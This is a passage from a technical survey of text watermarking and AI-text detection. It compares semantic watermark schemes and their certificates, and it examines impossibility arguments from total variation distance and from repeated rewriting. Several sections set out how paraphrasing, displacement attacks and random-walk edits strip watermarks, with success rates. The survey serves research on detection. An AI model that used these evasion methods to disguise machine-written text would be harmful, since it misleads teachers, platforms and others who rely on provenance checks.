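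The bound takes the limit d as given, and it is almost uninformative at realistic distances. Huo and colleagues found that most scores lie within 0.08 of zero, with the median close to zero. Once d exceeds about 0.003, the band therefore covers nearly every sentence and the bound approaches 100%. At d = 0.064, the band extends 0.36 on either side of the median. The calculation also treats the median as fixed, but the verifier estimates it from the preceding sentences, which the paraphraser may have changed.

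PMark did far better in tests than its bound. The table gives true positive rates at false positive rates of 1% and 5% for news-style text from Mistral-7B, before and after three programs paraphrased it.

| Watermark | No edits | Pegasus | Parrot | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMark | 100%; 100% | 93.0%; 96.8% | 93.6%; 97.6% | 95.2%; 98.8% |
| SemStamp | 92.5%; 95.8% | 80.9%; 87.9% | 77.9%; 86.3% | 69.2%; 80.0% |
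| k-SemStamp | 100%; 100% | 49.2%; 68.4% | 54.8%; 71.6% | 43.9%; 61.2% |
| KGW (green tokens) | 100%; 100% | 85.6%; 95.5% | 79.2%; 93.7% | 54.2%; 76.7% |

Marking sentences is not enough by itself, since KGW beat SemStamp against two of the three paraphrasers.

### Reordered, merged and split sentences

The certificate compares a sentence with its reworded version, but a paraphraser who works on the whole text need not leave one version per sentence. The three sentences of the bridge passage show what can happen:

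- **Reordering:** Moving "Traffic can resume tomorrow" to the front changes no sentence's embedding. But "Engineers inspected the bridge on Monday" now follows a different sentence, so SemStamp may test it against different valid regions, where it has about a 25% chance of a hit. In PMark all three sentences change position, and each position has its own key bits, so every piece of evidence becomes a coin flip.
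- **Merging:** "Engineers inspected the bridge on Monday, it is safe, and traffic can resume tomorrow" is a single sentence with a single embedding. SemStamp uses a text's first sentence only to choose the next valid regions, so it has nothing left to score.
- **Splitting:** "Engineers inspected the bridge. They did so on Monday." has two embeddings where the generator marked one. In SemStamp this can disturb three tests, those of both fragments and of the sentence after them.

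The premise would therefore have to cover every way of dividing the same content into sentences, not just bound how far a single sentence can move.

SwordStamp, a scheme by Diaa and colleagues, changes SemStamp in three ways to reduce these problems. It uses the same valid regions throughout the text, so reordering whole sentences cannot change the count, which is a real but narrow guarantee. The generator also considers all 64 candidates and picks the one deepest inside a valid region. Finally, the scheme marks pieces of sentences. It cuts any sentence of more than 15 words where the embeddings of the five words on either side differ most, and repeats until every piece is short enough. If somebody merges two long sentences, the verifier may cut them apart again near the original boundary. But the merged bridge sentence has only 14 words, so it would stay whole.

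Fixed regions weaken soundness. If all the sentences of a human text on a narrow topic fall in one region, and the key makes two of eight regions valid, the verifier will flag that text with a quarter of all possible keys. Diaa and colleagues set the threshold using human texts, which controls the average false positive rate but does not protect the writer of such a text.

### Results against whole-text rewriting

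Diaa and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the verifier missed the rewritten text and a language model scored that text at least 90% for preserving the content. They tested DIPPER, sentence-by-sentence paraphrasers, and a displacement attack, which favours rewrites whose embeddings lie far from the original under a public embedding model and needs neither the key nor the verifier. The table gives success rates at a 5% false positive rate, and also at 1% for the displacement attack. The k-SwordStamp version uses clusters instead of hyperplanes.

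| Scheme | Sentence by sentence | DIPPER | Displacement attack | Displacement attack, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 11.9% | 39.7% | 47.9% | 57.7% |
| k-SemStamp | 5.2% | 30.3% | 33.3% | 48.4% |
| PMark | 2.8% | 26.9% | 46.1% | 57.8% |
| SwordStamp | 5.2% | 6.5% | 18.7% | 30.2% |
| k-SwordStamp | 3.3% | 4.5% | 10.8% | 20.6% |

PMark was the hardest watermark to remove when the attack rewrote one sentence at a time, but among the easiest when the attack could restructure the text. Huo and colleagues had reported better results when GPT-3.5 paraphrased whole paragraphs and could merge and reorder sentences. PMark still caught 75% to 97% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, while k-SemStamp caught at most 10%. But that test used a version of PMark whose key bits depend on the meaning of the three preceding sentences instead of on position.

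SwordStamp's robustness came with a drop in the quality score for unedited text, from 80.6% with k-SemStamp to 76.2% with k-SwordStamp, and an increase in the number of candidates per sentence from about 5 to 107.

An attacker with the key and the verifier succeeded on 39.7% of k-SwordStamp texts and 65.5% of k-SemStamp texts. If a text has a rewrite that scores 90% and evades the verifier, no valid certificate can cover all its rewrites that score 90%, so at most about 60% of the k-SwordStamp texts could have such a certificate. A stricter definition of a faithful rewrite might allow certificates for more texts, because a rewrite can score 90% while contradicting the original in a few places.

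### Token biases based on meaning

A watermark can use meaning without depending on sentence boundaries. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) embed the preceding text and each likely next token. They transform the two embeddings with secret random matrices, then raise or lower the token's score according to the cosine similarity of the results. Synonyms get similar biases, and a word's bias stays similar when the preceding text is reworded.

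The context embedding comes from a multilingual model, so some of the signal can survive translation, which removes ordinary token watermarks. Of the schemes Schäfer and colleagues tested, their own had the highest detection rates after translation and was competitive after paraphrasing.

They say the signal fades smoothly as the meaning shifts, but a certificate would have the same problem as PMark's. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two unrelated directions is typically about 0.016. In the worst case, moving either transformed embedding slightly farther than that can turn a favoured token into a disfavoured one.

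### Certifying a declared list of paraphrases

One way to get a bound is to list the paraphrases it must cover. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) does this for document search. The user declares a finite list of rewordings of a text, and the system embeds them and finds R, the largest distance between a rewording's embedding and the original's. If embeddings have length 1, no rewording on the list can change the text's similarity to any document by more than R. So if the original's similarity to a document exceeds the search threshold by more than R, every listed rewording also passes. The proof assistant Lean checks the argument.

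The same R would work for a sentence watermark, because a sentence more than R from every hyperplane stays in its region under every listed paraphrase. But a provider who has the list can run the verifier on each entry instead. This check is exact and certifies at least as many sentences as R does. R's advantage is that it does not depend on the key.

The proof assumes that the listed rewordings are faithful, which Koomullil's system records explicitly, and it does not cover unlisted paraphrases. Koomullil's experiments used 25 paraphrases per text, a tiny fraction of what synonym substitution alone allows. Adding paraphrases to the list can increase R but not lower it.

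A larger R may also cover texts with a different meaning. For each of 209 questions of 10 to 20 tokens, Koomullil had GPT-5 write paraphrases and 15 edits that changed the meaning, and three other models checked the labels. With one embedding model, every meaning-changing edit moved the embedding farther than every paraphrase did for only 30% of the questions. With the model that Diaa and colleagues used for PMark, the figure was 20%. For the remaining questions, a radius large enough to cover all the listed paraphrases also covered at least one edit that changed the meaning. The questions are about as long as the units that sentence watermarks mark.

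On 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens, the figures rose to 100% and 98%. But a 200-token text has only about two such paragraphs. If a watermark marked paragraphs instead of sentences, with a quarter of the regions valid, both paragraphs of an unmarked text would land in valid regions by chance 6% of the time. The paragraph result is also surprisingly strong. The median gap implies that even the mildest change of meaning moved the embedding by a cosine distance of at least 0.195, about three times what Zha and colleagues measured for a full paraphrase. One altered date in a long paragraph should not have that effect, so some edits may have changed much more than their labels indicate.

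### Smoothing along natural variation

Another approach learns the permitted changes from data. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) finds an input's 500 nearest neighbours in a collection, measures how they vary, and adds Gaussian noise mostly along the directions in which they vary most. The usual Gaussian proof gives a radius in rescaled coordinates, where one unit is one standard deviation of the neighbours' variation. In the original space, the certified region is an ellipsoid stretched along the directions of greatest variation.

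Niazi and colleagues tested images and image representations, not text. In one test, a smile classifier had a certified accuracy of 92% at a noise level where ordinary smoothing gave 45%, though they point out that equal noise levels don't mean equally large changes.

The proof covers every point in the ellipsoid, but those points may not all be paraphrases. Sentences near "It is safe" in a collection may well include "It is not safe", so the learned directions can include changes of meaning. A faithful paraphrase can also fall outside the ellipsoid if it differs from the original in a direction in which the neighbours do not vary.

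The regions are also small. Niazi and colleagues used 100 noisy copies, so even a unanimous vote at their highest noise level in these tests gives a radius of only 1.5 standard deviations. A typical neighbour, measured the same way over 500 directions at once, is about 22 standard deviations away. The certificate therefore does not cover most of the real examples that define its shape.

The proof also keeps the noise fixed at the shape estimated for the original input. Someone checking a reworded essay has only the reworded version and would estimate the noise from that version's neighbours. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so the verdict might be different.

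### When good paraphrases fall in different regions

Le and colleagues designed their watermark, SeqMark, for tasks such as translation, where the few good versions of a sentence all mean nearly the same thing. They measured an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between good translations of a sentence. With three random hyperplanes, two such translations would fall in the same region about 78% of the time. If that region is not valid, the generator must choose a worse translation or leave the sentence unmarked.

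SeqMark samples 50 likely outputs, subtracts their average embedding and divides what remains into regions. This lowers the average similarity to 0.01 and the chance that two good translations share a region to about 13%. For single translated sentences, SeqMark's F1 score, which combines precision and the share of marked texts found, was 77.1%, compared with 65.9% for SemStamp.

Le and colleagues concede that a strong paraphraser could evade SeqMark by moving the text into another region. They report that current paraphrasers lowered a standard translation quality score from 85.0 to 80.1, but not how often the verifier still found the mark after paraphrasing. The experiment therefore shows only that these paraphrasers were poor.

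SeqMark works because the faithful translations of a sentence fall in different regions, which also causes the weakness. A translator has to keep the meaning, so the generator can mark a sentence only by choosing among these translations. If they all lay in one region, a certificate could cover every one of them, but the generator could not mark the sentence. In open-ended writing, a generator can choose between sentences that mean different things, so the faithful paraphrases of each could in principle share a region.

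## The impossibility argument from human-like text

If a language model wrote exactly as people do, no detector could distinguish its text from human text better than chance. Sadasivan and colleagues extended this to models that write almost as people do. Their limit on every detector's AUROC, mentioned earlier, depends only on the total variation distance between human and machine text. The proof is short and correct. It is harder to determine whether that distance is small for real models, and measurements from 2026 put it close to its maximum for ordinary, unedited machine text.

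### Total variation distance

Suppose people and a model answer a question about the bridge in only three ways, with these probabilities:

| Answer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "It's fine." | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "It is safe." | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "It remains safe." | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A detector that flags only "It remains safe" catches 50% of the model's answers and wrongly flags 20% of people's. No other choice of answers to flag gives a gap larger than these 30 percentage points, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.3. Half the sum of the absolute differences in the three rows is also 0.3.

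Schnell explains that if human and machine texts are equally common, no detector can have an average error below (1 − TV)/2, which is 35% here. Perfect detection requires a TV of 1, which means that no text could come from both a human and a machine.

TV is also the smallest share of texts that an adversary must change to make the model's output match human writing exactly. In the example, the adversary can do this by changing 60% of the "It remains safe" answers to "It's fine", which is 30% of all the model's answers.

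### The bound and its proof

At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the probabilities that the model and people give to that set, which differ by at most TV, so

TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

Now plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve, inside a square of area 1. The inequality keeps the curve out of a triangle in the top left corner, whose two shorter sides each have length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle's area gives

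AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 56% | 22% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |

An AUROC of 0.9 therefore requires a TV of about 0.55. Strict thresholds require a much higher TV. For example, catching 90% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

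The best detector can fall short of the bound. In the three-answer example, the bound is 0.755, but the best ranking of the answers has an AUROC of only 0.695. Sadasivan and colleagues construct a pair of distributions that attains the bound, so TV alone cannot give a tighter one. In general, the best detector's AUROC lies between 1/2 + TV/2 and the bound. For a TV of 0.1, this range is 0.55 to 0.595.

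### From the theorem to an impossibility claim

The theorem becomes an argument against detection only with two further premises:

1. When TV is small, no detector performs well.
2. As language models improve, the TV between their text and human text shrinks.
3. Where a gap remains, paraphrasing can close it.
4. Reliable detection will therefore fail.

Sadasivan and colleagues call the second premise an assumption and offer some evidence for it. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, goes further and argues that perfect detection is mathematically impossible because training drives machine text towards human text. That claim is easier to defend than it sounds, because a single text that either a person or a model might write is enough to rule out perfect detection. Such a text would not rule out a detector that errs once in a million texts.

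### Whose writing the model must match

The second premise treats human text as if it had a single distribution. Schnell objects that a mathematician's proof of a lemma and a schoolchild's exam answer do not come from the same distribution, and that a model's output distribution also changes with its version, prompt and settings.

Whether detection is possible can depend on which population of writers the model is compared with. Suppose half of all students always write "colour" and the other half always write "color", while a model uses each spelling in half of its essays. If nothing else differs, the TV between the model and the students as a group is 0, so a general detector is useless. But the TV between the model and any one student is 0.5, and a teacher who knows a student's habits can use that difference. Pooling writers can hide differences in this way, and the pooled TV is never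 larger than the average TV for the individual writers.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers the students whose writing is closest to a model's. Suppose the writing of 10% of students is within a total variation (TV) distance of 0.05 of the model's. A detector that catches 80% of machine essays must then flag at least 75% of the essays those students write themselves, which alone makes the false positive rate across all students at least 7.5%. If the university requires a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays.

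These results hold even if models never improve, but the percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured how many students write that much like a model.

The text that people publish is also changing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared more than 37,000 papers on language processing from the two years before and the two years after ChatGPT's release. Word choice and style shifted in broadly the same direction as when a model "improves" a human passage. Much of that shift probably comes from authors using models, so it doesn't show that unaided human writing has changed.

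*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tried to separate the two by keeping only sentences from 2025 that five detectors confidently classed as human. These differed from 2020 sentences mainly in subject matter, such as agents and tool use. But the filter would discard any human sentence that had come to resemble machine text, so it could easily miss such convergence.

### What training aims at

Ganie's case for convergence starts from the first stage of training, which teaches a model to predict human text. This stage reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much more surprising human text is to the model than to a perfect predictor. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits TV:

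TV ≤ √(D/2).

The requirement is severe for whole texts because D adds up over tokens. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.1, D must be at most 0.02. For a 200-token text, that is an average of 0.0001 per token, so the model's perplexity on human text would have to be within about 0.01% of the lowest value any predictor could reach. Steady progress in prediction is therefore far from enough to prove that TV is near zero. Missing this target doesn't prove that detection works either, since the inequality only limits TV from above.

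In later training, developers tune models to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly, which need not resemble what a typical person would write. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF* (2025) found that tuning Llama-7B on human feedback made its output longer, more repetitive and easier to detect. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector was 97.3% accurate on text from a base model and made no errors on text from versions tuned on preferences or trained to reason.

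*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared text from two generations of models with news articles written by people. The newer instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary and were no closer to the human articles.

Recent models seem to be converging in style. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) measured stylistic distances on a scale where two halves of one writer's texts are about 0.2 apart. All but one of the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were 0.21 to 0.24 from some Claude or GPT model, while earlier releases from the same labs were at least 0.27 away.

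A user can ask a model to imitate an author. The six models in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) still formed separate clusters when they imitated review authors, though that evidence comes partly from a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances. The commercial detectors that Epoch AI tested missed more texts when models imitated an author, so such prompts can probably reduce TV even if ordinary training doesn't.

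A new kind of generator might reduce it as well. In preliminary experiments, *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) found that detectors built for ordinary language models missed far more text from diffusion models, which do not write one token after another, than from those models. This shows that the detectors relied on the wrong signals for diffusion text, but others may exist.

### Estimating the distance for whole texts

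Nobody can compute TV for whole texts directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, so almost none of them will ever appear in a sample.

Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV in two ways in 2023. First, they trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, where they could calculate TV exactly, and found that it fell as the networks grew. Second, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups in the model's output with those in WebText, a collection of web pages. TV fell from the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest at every sequence length they tried.

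Both results are now mainly of historical interest. Sorting tokens into five groups discards most of the differences between texts, so the estimated total variation distance could fall while the true distance stays high. WebText is also the kind of text that GPT-2 learned to predict, and these models had no later tuning.

A word can be much more common in machine text than in human text and still contribute little to TV. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that two OpenAI models use words such as "tapestry" and "camaraderie" at more than 100 times the human rate. If one human text in 10,000 contained "tapestry" and one machine text in 100 did, that word alone would show only that TV is at least 0.0099. The large distances come from combining many small differences.

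A good detector provides a much better estimate. Any detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate is a lower bound on TV, and with equal numbers of human and machine texts this equals

2 × accuracy − 1.

In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) supply the data for such an estimate. They had 15 language models write 1,000 texts each, mostly of 150 to 300 words, and asked the same models to distinguish these texts from 1,000 written by humans. The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was 99.2% accurate on average. For each of the 15 generators, at least one detector had an accuracy of 98.6% or higher, which implies a TV of at least about 0.97.

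Garland's inequality also implies that, at 98.6% accuracy, no more than about 3% of the human texts could come from people whose writing is within a TV distance of 0.05 of the model's.

The 15 detectors were less accurate on average on text from the newest generators, with 80% accuracy for Llama 3.3 and 72.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. This decline mostly reflects weak detectors, so it is little evidence for the second premise. Qwen2.5-72B was right only 48.5% of the time on the same texts that Gemini classified almost perfectly. We can therefore infer very little about TV from a detector's failure, and no experiment of this kind can show that TV is small.

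The estimate of 0.97 applies to one collection. The human texts come from a public benchmark, so the detectors may have seen some of them in training, and the generators were instructed to write plain prose without headings or lists. Some of the measured distance may come from these choices. But the classifier described earlier, which caught 96% of machine-written scientific prose at a 0.1% false positive rate, implies a similar figure of about 0.96.

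### Whether paraphrasing closes the gap

The theorem also applies to paraphrases. A paraphrasing program's rewordings of a text form one distribution, and the texts people would write to express the same meaning form another. If the TV between the two is small, no detector can reliably separate them. Sadasivan and colleagues derive this as a corollary, but the corollary doesn't show that any actual paraphraser writes as people do. A paraphraser is usually another language model with a style of its own.

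Their experiments show why a falling detection rate is weak evidence here. They ran news-style text from GPT-2 once through a small paraphrasing model and measured the AUROC of several detectors.

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | 0.879 | 0.171 |
| Entropy of the predictions | 0.617 | 0.916 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large classifier | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The likelihood detector's AUROC of 0.171 is far below chance because the paraphrases had become less predictable than human text. Somebody who knew that the texts were paraphrases could use that difference by reversing the scores, which would give an AUROC of 0.829. The entropy detector improved. The trained classifier still caught 92.5% of the paraphrases at a 1% false positive rate, so the TV remained above 0.9.

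Paraphrasing reduced detection performance more on web articles about subjects such as marketing and cybersecurity, where the best AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.757. An AUROC of 0.757 requires a TV of only about 0.3. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) reports AUROCs between 0.858 and 0.973 for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on paraphrases by three small models.

These tests show that one round of paraphrasing often defeats a particular detector, but they don't show that it makes the text indistinguishable from human writing. Repeated paraphrasing might bring the distributions of machine and human text closer together, but that is a separate argument.

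### The reply from more samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but point out that TV depends on how much text the detector sees. For example, a social media account may have hundreds of posts. If the posts are independent and come from a fixed distribution, even a small difference between people's posts and a bot's becomes obvious with enough posts.

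Suppose the TV for a single post is 0.1. By definition, some set of posts exists that the bot writes 10 percentage points more often than people do, say 55% of the time against 45%. The detector counts how many of an account's n posts fall in this set and flags the account if more than half do. If δ is the TV for one post, the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits each error rate to e^(−nδ²/2). The TV for n posts is therefore at least

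1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2).

To guarantee an AUROC of 0.9, this must reach 0.8, which takes 461 posts. Chakraborty and colleagues' formula gives about 300 because it assumes that the best detector always attains the upper bound on AUROC, which the three-answer example disproves. Both numbers are higher than necessary. Under a normal approximation to the counts, about 80 posts are enough for an AUROC of 0.9, and about 320 would let a detector catch 90% of bots at a 1% false positive rate.

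Their experiments fit the general pattern, though some of the gains look too large. When a simple classifier judged pairs of passages instead of single ones, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Under a normal approximation, combining two independent scores that each have an AUROC of 0.73 would give only about 0.81. Some passages may have appeared in both training and test pairs, which could explain the difference. They also estimated that the best AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. But two sets of human passages would also share few six-word sequences, so this method would estimate a large distance even where none exists.

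### Independence and a moving target

The reply applies better to an account with many posts than to a single essay. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document depend on one another and that a teacher can't ask a student for several more essays.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a version of their guarantee for text whose sentences depend on one another. It divides a text into independent blocks, such as topics, and uses a number ρ to measure how strongly each sentence depends on the average of the earlier ones in its block. With a TV of 0.1 per sentence and blocks of ten sentences, their inequality guarantees an AUROC of 0.9 after about 600 sentences if ρ is 0. If ρ is 0.05, the guarantee takes about 60,000 sentences, and if ρ is above 0.056, the inequality gives no guarantee.

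A simpler test does better by using only one sentence from each block. These sentences are independent, so 461 blocks of ten sentences, or 4,610 sentences in total, are always enough. But an essay on one topic may be a single block, which would leave the test with only one sentence to use.

Dependence can also help the detector. Two essays by a student who always writes "colour" use the same spelling, while two essays by the model in the earlier example do so only half the time. The TV is 0 for one essay but 0.5 for a pair.

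An adversary can remove this clue by telling the model to keep to one spelling, which violates the assumption of a fixed distribution. The detector has to find a set of posts that the bot writes more often than humans do, and the bot's operator can switch models or prompts once that set becomes known. The operator can also mix in human text. If half of the bot's posts are copies of human ones, the TV per post falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the number of posts that suffices for the guarantee rises from 461 to 1,843.

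### Detection under contamination

The theorem by Li and colleagues, described earlier, gives the exact amount of replacement that defeats detection even with unlimited text. The three-answer example shows where this threshold comes from if we treat each answer as a single token. The model gives "It remains safe" 2.5 times as often as people do, the largest ratio of the three. Keeping 40% of the model's output leaves probabilities of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20 for the three answers. The adversary can fill the other 60% with "It's fine" and "It is safe" to bring the totals to the human probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

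If the adversary replaces less than 60%, "It remains safe" stays too common, which is detectable in a long enough text. If its assumptions hold, the theorem therefore shows when more samples make detection possible and when the impossibility argument applies.

The boundary is 60% because the theorem's adversary can't read each answer first. For someone who does, 30% is enough. The proof also assumes that each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, that the detector tests for text from one known model, and that people might use any word the model might use in the same context.

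A very rare word can determine how much text an adversary must replace to make detection impossible. If "tapestry" were the only difference between human and machine text, and the model used it 100 times as often as people do, the adversary would have to replace 99% of the tokens. But if people use it once in a million tokens, then after 98% replacement the surviving machine text might contain it twice in a million, and telling the two rates apart would take more than ten million tokens.

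The theorem gives no error rates for texts of a particular length, so tests of the floor on token scores, described earlier, are a better practical guide. At a target false positive rate of 5%, the floor raised the LRR detector's true positive rate by a median of 8.3 percentage points when human text replaced part of the machine text. On RAID, a benchmark with many kinds of alteration, the gain was 2.1 points with floors matched to the amount of alteration and 4.3 points with floors matched to its type. Under paraphrasing, the gain was 10 points.

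### Human-like sentences in machine text

Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, consider a difficulty that arises even without an adversary. Models and people write some of the same sentences, such as "Thank you for your letter." In four collections, Wu and colleagues found that a small share of sentences occurred word for word in both the human and the machine texts.

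They model a machine text as a mixture in which a share α of the sentences comes from the human distribution and the rest from a distinct machine distribution. If the sentences are independent, the number needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α)². With α = 0.5, detection takes four times as many sentences as with α = 0.

*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives matching limits on the error rates. If the total variation distance between human and distinctly machine-like sentences is 0.1 and α is 0, each error rate is at most 10% after 461 sentences. This limit rises to 56% when α is 0.5.

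The result is valid, but it adds less difficulty than it may seem to. If a share α of machine sentences follows the human distribution, the TV between all machine sentences and human ones is (1 − α)δ, where δ is the TV between the remaining machine sentences and human ones. The theorem for independent sentences is then Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem with (1 − α)δ in place of δ. Any TV estimated from complete machine texts, such as the 0.97 above, already includes the effect of human-like sentences.

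A sentence that occurs in both collections can still be evidence. If a model writes "Thank you for your letter" ten times as often as people do, finding it in a text makes machine authorship more likely.

### What a secret key changes

A watermark can make machine text detectable even if the model writes exactly as people do. Suppose sentences come in pairs, such as "It is safe" and "It's safe", and the two sentences in each pair are equally common. A random key selects one sentence from each pair, and the watermarked model writes only the selected sentences, each twice as often as before. Averaged over all keys, every sentence keeps its original probability.

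For an outsider who sees one text, the TV between marked and human text is therefore 0, so no detector without the key can have an AUROC above 0.5. The key holder checks whether every sentence is a selected one. Marked text always passes, while 20 human sentences from different pairs all pass with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

The AUROC bound still holds for the key holder, but the relevant TV is between human text and text made with this particular key, and here that distance is almost 1. The TV is 0 only for the mixture over all keys, which hides the pattern each key produces. An outsider who saw many texts made with one key might notice that some sentences never appear. The pseudorandom codes described earlier prevent any efficient program without the key from detecting even that.

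The theorem applies again when text is paraphrased. Under another corollary by Sadasivan and colleagues, the rate at which a verifier flags a paraphraser's rewordings of a text s is at most the rate at which it flags human rewordings of s plus the TV between the two distributions of rewordings. They conclude that if a paraphraser writes as people do, either the paraphrasing removes the watermark or the verifier falsely flags people's writing.

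That depends on what the people were doing. If they reworded the marked text s themselves, flagging their versions is correct, because the text came from the model, and a robust watermark could survive both their rewording and the paraphraser's. If they wrote about the same subject without having seen s, flagging them would be a false positive, and the dilemma holds. A paraphraser that matched that kind of writing would have removed every trace of the original wording.

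### Pseudorandom sampling

Even an unmarked model chooses its words using a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random. With a 64-bit seed, a model can give at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different responses to one prompt, a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens. A person would almost never write one of these responses by chance, so the true TV is close to 1. Some critics therefore concluded that the bound places no meaningful limit on detecting text from real models.

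Sadasivan and colleagues answer with a second theorem. For any detector that runs in polynomial time,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2 + ε,

where TV is now the distance for a model with true randomness. The extra term ε is the largest difference in how often an efficient program could accept truly random and pseudorandom output. For a cryptographic generator with a long seed, ε is negligible.

The theorem doesn't cover a detector with unlimited computing power, which could try every seed. It gives little protection to a model with a short seed. For example, someone with the model and the prompt could test all of the about 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds. The theorem also doesn't apply to anyone who knows the seed, such as a watermark verifier, whose key acts as the seed and lets it recompute choices that look random to everyone else.

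## The impossibility argument from repeated rewriting

The argument from human-like text doesn't rule out robust watermarks, because a secret key can make watermarked text easy to recognise even if the model writes exactly as people do. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a second argument that does apply to them. It proves that an adversary who keeps making small changes to a text, and undoes any that lower its quality, can eventually reach a good text that has no connection to the key. The argument's weak point is how long this may take. In later experiments, rewritten texts were still traceable to their originals after hundreds of changes, although many had already lost the watermark.

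### What the adversary must be able to do

The theorem concerns strong watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues define as those that no adversary with realistic computing power can remove without making the text clearly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as a limited number of edits.

Quality here means how well a text answers the prompt, not how closely it matches the original. Someone with a watermarked essay therefore needs only an essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase of the original. But the adversary can't resort to gibberish, which the adversary behind the 1 − 1/q limit on codes could.

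The adversary needs a way to judge quality and a program that makes small random changes. The program may often damage the text, as long as each change has at least some fixed chance of not lowering the quality. A series of these changes must also be able to turn any good answer into any other without passing through a bad one. The adversary doesn't need to know the key or the watermarking scheme, or to have an unmarked model as good as the marked one.

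Zhang and colleagues defend the first requirement by arguing that judging an answer is no harder than writing it. They concede that some prompts leave nothing to change, such as a request to solve a set of equations and print the solution in a fixed format, but such an answer has no room for a watermark either. They expect better models to help the adversary, partly because a model that can satisfy very elaborate prompts will sometimes have only one good answer, which it can't watermark.

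Computer code is a harder case. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) points out that checking whether a program does exactly what a prompt asks is tied to the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. But an adversary does not need a judge if every change preserves the program's behaviour by design, as consistently renaming a variable normally does.

### A random walk that forgets its start

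The three-sentence bridge passage shows how small changes can erase evidence of the original text. Suppose each sentence has two acceptable wordings, such as "It is safe" and "It's safe", so there are eight possible texts. At each step, the adversary picks one of the three sentences at random and tosses a coin to choose its wording. The last column below gives the total variation distance between the distribution of the walk's position and the uniform distribution over the eight texts.

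| Steps | Chance of being at the original text | Distance from an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.875 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.01 |

After ten steps, all eight texts are almost equally likely wherever the walk began. This is called mixing, and the mixing time is the number of steps it takes to get within a chosen distance of the final distribution.

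A strict judge can prevent mixing. Suppose a text contains the words "harbour" and "grey", and the judge rejects any text that combines British and American spelling. An adversary who changes one word at a time can never reach the version with "harbor" and "gray", because the judge rejects the text with only one of the two spellings changed. The walk also fails to settle if it follows a fixed cycle.

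### From mixing to removal

Once the walk has mixed, its final text depends on the prompt, the judge and the program that makes the changes, but hardly at all on the marked text it started from. Soundness limits how often the verifier flags text written without the key, so the verifier flags the final text with a probability of at most the false positive rate plus the remaining distance. If both are 1%, the watermark survives at most 2% of the time.

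The adversary sets its quality threshold from the quality of the marked text, so the threshold can depend on the key. If quality is graded on a five-point scale, this dependence can multiply the false positive term by at most five. An adversary who fixes the threshold in advance avoids the dependence.

The main version of the theorem guarantees the adversary a success rate of only about one half, or 49.5% at a 1% false positive rate. It assumes that the good answers are connected only at or above the median quality of marked texts, so it gives no guarantee when the adversary starts with a text below that median. Extending the assumption to lower-quality texts raises the guaranteed success rate to close to 99%. The number of attempted changes is proportional to the mixing time divided by the chance that a change preserves quality.

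### Why the edit theorems still hold

The walk has no limit on the number of edits. The counting certificate described earlier covers any 21 edits to a 200-token text. Putting the first sentence of the bridge passage into the passive takes five edits, so five changes of that size can take a text outside the certified set. If each step of the walk changes one token, though, the certificate guarantees that the verifier will flag the text for at least the first 21 steps.

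Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks exist and can be useful, for example to keep machine text out of training data or to catch people who make little effort to hide their use of it.

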